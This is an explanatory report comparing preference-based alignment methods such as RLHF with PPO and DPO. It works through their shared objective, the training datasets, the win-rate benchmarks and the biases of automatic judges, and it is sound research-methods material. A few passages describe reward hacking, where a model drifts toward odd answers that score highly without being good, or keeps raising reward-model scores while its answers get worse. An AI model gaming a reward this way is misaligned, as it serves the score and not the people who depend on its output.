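# Comparing preference-based alignment methods on summarisation and assistant benchmarks

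## What are preference-based alignment methods, and what does it mean to compare them?

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use them late in building a chat assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. After that first stage alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", gave George W. Bush's name and then continued into governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training stages, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

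Several methods are now available for this stage. The oldest trains a separate reward model on people's choices and then applies a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs of answers. Dozens of DPO variants followed, along with newer reinforcement-learning algorithms such as GRPO. Most were introduced with a claim that they outperform earlier methods. These claims are hard to combine because, as Li (2026) complains in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, each paper uses its own base models, datasets and tests.

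### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Before preference training, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. SFT needs people or stronger models to write good answers. Comparing two existing answers is often easier, and it also provides examples of what to avoid. The basic unit of data is therefore the preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with w for "winning" and l for "losing". The rejected answers matter, since a summarisation model that Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned on the chosen answers alone did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from.

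A pair records an order and no distance. To turn many such orders into a number for each answer, the classic method trains a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

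where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that a labeller picks A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Only the difference counts, so a reward score has no natural zero, and the scores of answers to two different prompts need not lie on a common scale. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the observed choices become as probable as possible, which comes down to minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) averaged over the pairs.

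The formula allows for a labeller sometimes picking the weaker answer, but it cannot represent two groups of labellers with opposite tastes, because it gives each answer one score for everybody. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that assuming uniform preferences tends to skew a model towards the majority of labellers.

### The shared objective

PPO with a reward model and DPO start from the same goal. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point (normally the SFT model). The goal is to maximise

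average reward r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over the prompts and over the answers that the trained model generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's: the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the trained model's own answers. The number β sets the price of moving.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. If the model drifts too far without a penalty, it can learn to produce strange answers that score highly without being good, or to repeat a few high-scoring answers. Researchers usually optimise this objective with reinforcement learning because the model must generate a whole answer before it can be scored. PPO uses a second network to estimate expected reward, while GRPO instead compares the scores of several answers to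 the same prompt.

### How DPO turns the objective into a loss on pairs

Suppose for a moment that the true reward is available. Flip the sign of the objective and divide by β, and the task becomes one of minimising the average of

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, because r/β equals log exp(r/β). The denominator then reads π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the reference model's probability for each answer, scaled up or down by the reward. These products do not add up to one across all answers, so divide them by their sum, Z(x). The expression is now the KL divergence between the trained model and this rescaled distribution, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the trained model at all. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best possible model is

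π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

To see what β does, suppose the reference model produces each of two answers 50% of the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best model then produces the better answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1.

As a recipe this is useless, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

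r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Any language model, set beside a reference model, thus implies a reward for each answer. And the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β · log Z(x) is identical for both answers, so it cancels:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β · log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

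The last step is the same as in training the reward model. The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs, and gradient descent on it updates the language model directly, without generating any answers during training. Variants of DPO keep this approach but change part of it, such as the shape of the loss function or whether there is a reference model.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only at the ideal optimum, and only if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reference model gives every answer some probability. The title of *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the equivalence as dependent on an implicit assumption. In practice, the number of preference pairs is finite and training stops before the optimum. PPO also learns from scored answers generated by the current model, whereas DPO learns only from the answers in the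 dataset. The two methods can therefore produce different models despite having the same objective in theory, and the mathematical equivalence doesn't show which model is better.

### One DPO loss by hand

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a 30-token answer averaging −1.5 per token has a log-probability of −45. The table uses invented numbers, with β = 0.1 and natural logarithms. The margin is the chosen answer's change in log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the rejected answer's change.

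| State of training | Chosen answer (trained / reference) | Rejected answer (trained / reference) | Margin | β × margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −45 / −45 | −48 / −48 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | −42 / −45 | −50 / −48 | 3 − (−2) = 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both down | −50 / −45 | −58 / −48 | −5 − (−10) = 5 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Wrong order | −48 / −45 | −46 / −48 | −3 − 2 = −5 | −0.5 | 0.974 |

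In the second row, the chosen answer has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 2, a margin of 5. Multiplying the margin by 0.1 gives 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model now implies a 62% chance that a labeller prefers the chosen answer. The negative logarithm of σ(0.5) is 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start, when the implied chance was 50%.

In the third row both answers have become less probable, but the loss is the same because it depends only on the margin. According to Lambert, a core issue with DPO is that training tends to lower the probability of both answers, the rejected one more steeply. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that don't appear in the preference data.

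The model still ranks the pair in the fourth row in the wrong order. The size of each DPO update is proportional to the implied chance of the wrong order, which is 0.38 in the second row and 0.62 in the fourth, so the pairs the model currently gets wrong produce the largest updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

Raising β from the default of 0.1 to 0.5, the value used for summarisation, reduces the loss in the second row to 0.079. The model then has little left to learn from the pair after a shift that would leave much to learn at β = 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point, as intended.

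### Online training, offline training and best-of-N

Training is online when the model learns from scores on answers it generates during training, and offline when it learns from a fixed set of pairs. PPO and GRPO are online, while standard DPO is offline. The loss alone does not determine which kind a method is, because online DPO applies the same loss to new pairs of answers that the current model writes and a judge or reward model ranks. Comparing PPO with standard DPO therefore varies both the source of the answers and the rule for learning from them.

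Best-of-N sampling requires no training beyond the reward model. The SFT model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Researchers like it as a baseline because it shows what the reward model can achieve without the difficulties of reinforcement learning, but the SFT model must generate N answers for every query. Rafailov and colleagues found that on dialogue the benefit levelled off at N = 128.

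### Win rate

Summaries and conversational answers can rarely be checked against a correct solution, so the usual score is the win rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a comparison answer. The judge may be a person or another language model.

A win rate means little unless the opponent is specified. Rafailov and colleagues tested summarisation on Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Against the human-written summaries, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. These rates do not show how often DPO beats PPO, so the researchers also compared the two directly, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measures each model against the SFT model of its own size, and cautions that these win rates are not comparable across sizes.

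What a win rate means also depends on which verdicts the judge can give. If the judge must choose A or B, 50% means the two models are level. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), judges could also declare a tie or fail both answers, and the model with additional DPO training led the SFT-only model with a win rate of only 28.0%, though the lead was too small to be statistically conclusive.

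### What a comparison must hold fixed

A comparison meant to teach us about training methods should vary only the method and keep the starting model, preference data, tuning budget, test prompts and judge the same. The main reason for being this strict, according to Lambert, is that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data. A small accidental difference in either can outweigh the effect of the method.

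In the 2023 DPO paper's summarisation test, DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, the paper tried a publicly released PPO model rather than training its own, found no setting in which that model beat a base model, and used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. The dialogue result is therefore weak evidence of how DPO compares with a well-run PPO. Starting models can also differ between papers even when they share a name. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, while *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) starts from the base Llama-3-8B after SFT on a public set of conversations. Differences between the DPO scores in these two papers may therefore reflect the starting models.

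Comparing methods from the same starting model shows only how they rank for that model. Li ran eight algorithms in one codebase on models of the same family and tested them on grade-school mathematics. Among the offline methods, the variant SimPO came last with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 38.7% correct, and first with a 7-billion-parameter model, at 85.8%. Mathematics is a different task from summarisation. The largest models were also trained with a technique that updates only a small set of added weights, although a check at 3 billion parameters suggested that this did not cause the change in ranking. The reversal is large enough to make any ranking from a single model size provisional.

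It is hard to ensure that two methods use the same data. PPO can use prompts without labelled answers, and did so in the TL;DR experiment, while DPO used only the labelled pairs. Methods that use the same data can also need different amounts of memory. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that classic RLHF keeps four models in memory during training and DPO keeps two. An experimenter has to decide whether a fair comparison requires the same labelled pairs, the same prompts or the same computing time, and that choice can favour one method.

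Tuning causes the most trouble because identical settings don't treat every method equally. Li gave the methods the same learning rate and the same β of 0.1, which removes one kind of bias but may introduce another. DPO multiplies β by the log-probability of a whole answer, while SimPO multiplies it by the average log-probability per token, so the same β has a much weaker effect in SimPO. Lambert also notes that losses without a reference model, including SimPO's, are more sensitive to the learning rate. A fair comparison uses the same number of trial runs to find the best settings for each method. Papers that introduce a method often tune it carefully but leave the baselines at their default settings. By contrast, Rafailov and colleagues reported that they had hardly tuned DPO's β for summarisation.

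When the true reward is known, methods can also be compared at the same KL divergence from the reference model. In an experiment on film reviews, the same authors used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, did 22 training runs at different settings, and plotted the reward each model reached against its KL divergence. Without this control, a method can look better simply because its settings let the model move further from the reference model.

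*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares methods by how well they optimise for a fixed "ground-truth" reward model. It uses 1,024 prompts to choose settings, then tests on another 1,024 of the same kind and 805 from elsewhere, and reports win rates over the SFT model with 95% confidence intervals. Because the reward model is fixed and explicit, the results show clearly which method optimises a given target best, but they don't measure whether people would like the answers.

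Most papers use a commercial language model as the judge, but the choice of model varies. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used GPT-4.1 to save money, while *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to favour concise summaries, DPO's win rate over PPO on the same summaries rose from 47% to 54%, reversing their ranking. Comparisons should also control for sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words. PPO's summaries were best at temperature 0 and fell to the level of the untuned GPT-J at high temperatures.

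### Generalisation, robustness and stability

A win rate measures how good one trained model is on one set of prompts. How far we can rely on that result depends on how the score changes with different test prompts, preference labels or random seeds in training. We can't determine any of these effects from a single win rate.

Generalisation is how well the gains carry over to new prompts. The in-distribution test uses prompts of the same kind as the training data, and the out-of-distribution test uses prompts of a different kind. The generalisation gap is the first score minus the second. Rafailov and colleagues took their models trained on Reddit posts and had them summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate dropped from about 61% to 36% and PPO's from 57% to 26%, gaps of 25 and 31 points. The summaries used for comparison also changed, from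 ones written by Reddit users to ones of news stories. Part of each drop may therefore reflect better comparison summaries, so the difference between the two gaps is more informative than either gap alone. A small gap is not necessarily good, since a model that learned nothing would also have one. Xiao and colleagues rate DPO as weak and classic RLHF as strong out of distribution, the reverse of the order in that early test.

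Robustness here means how well a method copes with label noise, which is preference labels that are wrong or inconsistent. To measure it, an experimenter swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of the pairs, retrains the model, and records how much quality falls as that share grows. The worked example suggests why noise could harm DPO, since the loss gives a mislabelled pair the same heavy weight as a correctly labelled pair that the model has got wrong. Xiao and colleagues argue that a separate reward model smooths out such errors while DPO overfits to them. But the reward model's own loss has the same form and weighting, so the formula alone does not predict this difference, and testing for it requires retraining on corrupted labels.

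A method is stable if repeating the same recipe gives the same result. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes details such as the order of the examples, and the spread of scores across seeds is called the seed variance. A method is also unstable if a slight change in learning rate ruins it, or if quality peaks halfway through training and then declines. Measuring any of this takes repeated runs, which cost money, and many papers report only one run per method. In Li's experiments, the standard deviation of DPO's score across seeds was 0.61 percentage points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.01 with the 3-billion-parameter model, though the second figure comes from only two runs. At the larger size, if one method beat another by two points in a single run of each, the difference could easily be luck.

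## Which summarisation and assistant datasets are used, and what does each one test?

Researchers who compare preference-based methods mostly use the same few collections of preference pairs for training and the same few sets of prompts for testing. The collections differ in who compared the answers, how carefully they worked, and which models wrote the answers.

### Human choices in TL;DR, HH and HelpSteer3

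The TL;DR dataset consists of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters themselves ("TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read"). The original collection has about three million posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) cut it down to 123,169, mainly by keeping subreddits that a general reader would understand, posts of at most 512 tokens and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues then paid people to compare pairs of summaries of the same post, some written by the posters and the rest by a changing collection of OpenAI models. Their paper reports 64,832 comparisons, while *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports 92,000, so two papers that both use TL;DR may not have used the same pairs for training.

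OpenAI took unusual care over the labels. Recruits completed a paid trial in which they saw, for some pairs, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Even so, two labellers agreed on only 72% of the training pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, on 73% of a subset of the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the comparisons being difficult and subjective.

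Disagreement of this size limits how accurate a reward model can appear. Suppose that every pair has a better summary and that each labeller independently picks it with probability p. Two labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.72 when p is about 0.83. A reward model that always picked the better summary would match only about 83% of the labels, and fewer if some pairs are harder than others. Under these assumptions, an accuracy of 75% is at most about 8 points below the maximum.

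The main defects of TL;DR are that its topics are narrow and that most of its summary pairs have a judgement from only one labeller. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships, and some are offensive because Reddit moderates lightly. When three labellers judged the same pair, using their majority vote raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

The Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues came from a looser process. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models, which offered two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, the workers picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the other reply is used as the chosen answer in training.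 The helpfulness part has about 118,000 comparisons and the harmlessness part about 44,000. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives each part just over 40,000 training examples, roughly the size of Anthropic's first batch, so "HH" can also refer to different sets of data in different papers.

Bai and colleagues screened the workers on their writing but not on their choices between replies. They later found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of roughly 320 pairs, though they suspected the sample was a poor one. The figure is low given that the dataset leaves out every pair on which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. In the helpfulness part of the dataset, conversations continue from the better reply, but in the harmlessness part they continue from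 the worse one, so a model has to learn harmless behaviour from conversations that keep deteriorating. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

Human preference labels are expensive, and few recent datasets of them are public. According to Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data*, the largest of these are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, has just over 40,000 pairs and covers programming, science and several languages, whereas TL;DR and HH are in English. Its drawback for comparing methods is that most published results predate it, so a new result can be compared with few earlier ones.

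### One Reddit post, from prompt to verdict

Stiennon and colleagues picked out a post from a wedding-planning subreddit as a hard case, and it shows what labelling one example can involve. The writer is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress on Friday. Her mother left when she was 14, her future mother-in-law is coming along, and she is afraid of breaking down in the shop and seeming ungrateful. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together.

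The model receives the subreddit name, title and post, followed by "TL;DR:", and continues the text. Summary A covers doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B covers only the fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law. The labeller first reads both summaries without the post and writes down what each seems to mean, which makes ambiguities easier to notice. The labeller then reads the post and marks on a nine-point scale how confidently they prefer one summary to the other.

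Summary A covers more of the post but contains an error, since the writer never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B is accurate but misses most of the story. OpenAI told labellers to give more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but left the trade-off to their judgement. Four labellers chose A and three chose B.

It is unusual for one pair to have seven votes. If only one of these seven people, picked at random, had labelled it, A would have had a 57% chance of becoming the chosen summary and B a 43% chance. Either way, the resulting preference pair would look the same as one on which all seven agreed.

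The procedure for a test post is much the same, except that one of the two summaries is usually the poster's own. If the labeller, or a language model used in the labeller's place, prefers the tested model's summary, that counts as a win.

### GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label a whole training set. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The resulting 255,864 scored answers are enough for about 340,000 preference pairs. Most comparisons of methods use far fewer because they take only one pair per prompt. According to Lambert, this pair usually consists of the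 highest-rated answer and a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Cui and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's choices resemble people's by asking three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback. On this small sample, GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, about as often as two students agreed with each other (54.7% to 58.1%). These figures are lower than the 72% for TL;DR partly because the judges could declare ties, which lowers chance agreement to 33%.

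A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted the human choice on 66.8% of TL;DR pairs and 66.7% of pairs from the helpfulness part of HH. When Cui and colleagues added human-labelled pairs to the training data, including pairs from those two datasets, accuracy rose to 74.0% and 71.0%. GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback evidently capture much of what human labellers wanted, but each human-labelled dataset also reflects particular preferences that a model has to learn from that dataset.

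Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as labellers can favour long answers, certain styles and certain positions in the prompt. They also added no conversations specifically about safety, so UltraFeedback is poorly suited to studying harmlessness. It also contains all the questions from TruthfulQA, a common test of factual accuracy. Unless researchers remove these questions before training on the original release, any TruthfulQA improvement they report comes from testing the model on questions it has already seen.

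The pool of 17 models causes a more basic difficulty, because theoretical work commonly assumes that the reference model wrote both answers in a pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) note in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that in practice the answers may come from a different model, or from many, and they argue that DPO is sensitive to this mismatch. In their analysis, PPO does not depend on the reference model in the same way, but it does depend on an accurate reward model. TL;DR and HH have the same problem for anyone who trains a model other than the ones that wrote the answers, which means nearly everyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic. A ranking of methods on any of these datasets is therefore a ranking for training on answers written by other models. Lambert says that pairs written by the model in training, or by a closely related model, are particularly important for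 effective RLHF.

### The test sets and their comparison answers

| Test set | Prompts | Comparison answer | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | About 6,000 held-out posts, usually sampled | The poster's own summary | People or a GPT-4 model |
| CNN/DailyMail | About 11,500 news articles, usually sampled | The news site's highlights | People or a GPT-4 model |
| HH | About 2,000 dialogues in each part | The chosen reply | A GPT-4 model |
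| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 general instructions | GPT-4-1106-preview | GPT-4-1106-preview |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 difficult questions from real users | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-1106-preview |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | Usually none; the judge gives a mark out of 10 | GPT-4 |

The same models can rank differently on the two larger assistant tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, trained the base version of Llama-3-8B with nine offline methods and tested each resulting model on both. The DPO variant CPO had a higher win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (24.6% against 21.9%) but a much lower one on Arena-Hard (12.2% against 23.0%). Arena-Hard has harder, more technical questions, so a method that makes everyday answers more appealing may not do well on it. AlpacaEval 2 also reports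 a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers, and on that measure DPO led CPO by two points.

CNN/DailyMail has a different weakness, the quality of its reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate these summaries and, as a crude alternative, the first three sentences of each article. The first three sentences scored 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. Some of the difference was due to length, but at equal length the first three sentences would still have scored slightly higher than the references, at an estimated 5.68. The researchers read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the reference scored at least three points lower. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article.

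The 2023 DPO paper found that models trained on Reddit posts had low win rates against reference summaries of news articles, even though those references were not especially good. Length could explain some of the losses. In the 2020 experiment, Reddit-trained models wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on news, and longer summaries tend to get higher marks for coverage.

### How the comparison answer changes what a win means

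On TL;DR, a model wins when judges prefer its summary to the line or two that a Reddit user wrote to sum up their own post. Labellers gave the Reddit summaries full marks for overall quality 23% of the time, compared with 45% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. In 2020, a model with 1.3 billion parameters already beat the posters 61% of the time. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) describes hiring experienced annotators, whose own summaries proved excellent when human judges compared them with the Reddit ones. Beating the posters is progress over imitating them, but it doesn't show that a model summarises as well as a competent writer. Summary length also affects the results. Adjusting for it lowered the PPO models' win rates by about five percentage points, leaving the 6.7-billion-parameter model at about 65%.

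On HH, the 2023 DPO paper counted a win whenever GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to the chosen reply in the dataset. The chosen reply was only the better of two generated by a 2022 model, and both may have been bad. Lambert says more generally that a chosen answer is often just less wrong than the rejected one. Bai and colleagues used a stronger baseline by hiring professional writers to play the assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the best HH model to the writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues warned against treating this result as representative of real use.

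The win rate against the SFT model is the most direct measure of what preference training added, and a rate of 50% means it added nothing. The result also depends on how good the SFT model was, since a poor one can make every method look effective.

When the opponent is a commercial model, the score depends on which one is used. The first version of AlpacaEval used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and Cui and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model trained with PPO beat it 86.3% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B with further DPO training won only 41.3% of the time. These figures don't show that the older model was better, because its opponent was far weaker and the judges also differed.

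The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much the gap between two methods' win rates can depend on the opponent. If judges prefer method A to method B 60% of the time in direct comparisons, A's odds of beating B are 1.5 to 1. The formula then implies that A's odds of beating any third model are 1.5 times B's.

| How often B beats the opponent | How often A beats it | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|
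| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 points |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 points |

The same superiority produces a ten-point difference against an equal opponent but only three or four points against a very weak or very strong one. Percentage improvements mislead in the other direction, because they make gains from a low starting win rate look large. In the last row, A's relative improvement over B is 43%. Yuan and colleagues report that their own DPO variant, HyPO, improved on DPO by 41.2% on average, and much of that average comes from results with low win rates. For the base Mistral-7B on Arena-Hard, the win rate rose six points, from 7.9% to 13.9%, a relative improvement of 76%. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose 8.6 points, from 40.9% to 49.5%, a relative improvement of only 21%.

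### The two usual recipes

Researchers tend to use these datasets in fixed combinations. The older combination is TL;DR for summarisation and HH for dialogue, which the 2023 DPO paper and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* both used. Researchers fine-tune a model on the posters' summaries or the chosen replies, train it on the human-labelled pairs, and test it on held-out posts and dialogues. The answers are fairly short, which keeps the experiments cheap, and the training preferences come from people. However, the tasks are narrow and reflect what assistants could do in 2020 and 2022.

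The newer recipe is to train on UltraFeedback and test on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Yuan and colleagues used both of its standard forms. In the "base" form, they took a model with no post-training, fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset, and then trained it for one pass through about 61,000 preference pairs. In the "instruct" form, they skipped the fine-tuning and started from a model its developer had already trained to follow instructions.

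The choice between the base and instruct forms matters more than the choice of method. With Llama-3-8B, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.9% in the base form and 41.3% in the instruct form. This 19-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the nine methods in either form.

The newer recipe covers a much wider range of requests than TL;DR and HH, and it needs no human labellers at any stage. But it relies on GPT-4 models to score the training answers, write the comparison answers and judge the results, so a method could improve its results by learning what those models in particular rate highly.

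### Whether models have outgrown the tests

Yuan and colleagues still used the newer recipe in 2026. HH is also still used as training data. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained on HH, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3, and tracked training mainly through the loss on held-out pairs and the KL divergence from the reference model, neither of which requires an opponent's responses for comparison. MT-Bench has become less common. The 2024 paper that introduced SimPO used it alongside AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but Yuan and colleagues, who closely followed that paper's set-up, left it out of their main comparison. MT-Bench separates methods poorly because it has only 80 questions and good models' scores cluster near the top.

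AlpacaEval 2 is close to its limits even for small models. Its comparison answers come from GPT-4-1106-preview, which dates from November 2023. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO was already level with it, at 49.2%, and HyPO brought the same model to 54.9%. On Arena-Hard, the DPO and HyPO versions scored 35.5% and 38.9%, so that test leaves more room for improvement, although its comparison answers come from an even older GPT-4. Today's leading commercial models would beat both opponents on most prompts, so real differences between them would shrink to a few points. The tests remain usable because researchers apply them to models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, many of them from 2023 and 2024. It is unclear whether their rankings would hold for current models. A second version of Arena-Hard, released in 2025, has new prompts and stronger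 comparison answers, but its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

Prompts can stay useful after their comparison answers have become too easy to beat, because they can be used to compare models directly with each other. Yuan and colleagues also compared HyPO with DPO this way on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with the same starting model and training settings, and HyPO won 55.9% of the time. This kind of comparison doesn't lose sensitivity as both models improve, as long as the judge can still tell their answers apart.

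## Can automatic judges tell which model is better?

A win rate depends on the judge as well as the two models. Researchers have scored models using word overlap with a reference text, reward models, other language models and human raters. Each of these scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with better answers. Such errors distort a comparison of methods most when they favour one method over another.

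### Word overlap with a reference

ROUGE, the traditional measure for summaries, counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. In a simple version, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. If the reference is "I am afraid of crying in the shop", the summary "I am not afraid of crying in the shop" scores 0.94 because it contains all eight reference words, although it means the opposite. "The writer worries she will burst into tears while trying on dresses" shares only the word "the" and scores 0.10.

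More references would help with paraphrases, but Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, point out that it is hard to collect enough to cover the valid answers to open-ended requests. Scores are also less reliable when the references are weak, as they are in CNN/DailyMail. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from models trained on human feedback, which are the kind this report compares.

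### Scores from a reward model

PPO trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. A higher score after training shows that the optimisation worked, but the score could rise even if the reward model measured only length. Using it as evidence of quality is therefore circular. Using it to compare PPO with DPO is also unfair to DPO, which does not train against that reward model. Past a certain point, further PPO training can raise the score while the answers get worse.

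In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much such scores can be trusted. They trained reward models on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to open questions, labelled by people), Stack (technical answers, ranked by user votes) and RLCD (dialogues with artificially generated preferences). On held-out pairs, the reward models picked the preferred answer 61.5%, 70% and 80% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time. On WebGPT, standard PPO raised the average reward from −0.45 to 0.25, while a version that rescaled the reward during training reached only −0.05. The second model is clearly worse by reward, but LLM judges rated the two about level, at 49% to 51%. The second model's answers were little more than half as long.

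The training reward is still a fair measure of how well a method optimises a given target, as in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*.

Scoring with a separate reward model avoids the direct circularity. It also takes less compute, because a reward model outputs one number while an LLM judge usually has to write out a verdict. In 2024 Lambert argued in his newsletter, Interconnects, that reward models were better than general-purpose language models at ranking two answers. His evidence came from RewardBench, a test of reward models that he helped to build, on which the best scores had passed 90%. He acknowledged doubts about whether reward models that score well on RewardBench also give good results when used for training.

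A separate reward model may not be independent either. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 700,000 pairs, merged from HH, UltraFeedback and other sources, that developers have used to train several open reward models. If one of these models scores a language model that also learned from UltraFeedback, the two may have learned the same quirks.

### The argument for win rate

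Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only measure that preference data can justify without further assumptions. They start from the simplest case, with one prompt, a model that always gives one answer, and an opponent that always gives another. Here a higher chance of being preferred must mean a higher score. They also require the score to weight cases by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model A three quarters of the time and like model B otherwise, its score must be three quarters of A's plus one quarter of B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of the opponent's answers.

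Any model is a mixture of models that each give a fixed answer, so the weighting rule extends the result for fixed-answer models to all models. The score must be the average of h(p) over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, where p is the chance that the model's answer wins and h is any increasing function. Setting h(p) = p gives the ordinary win rate.

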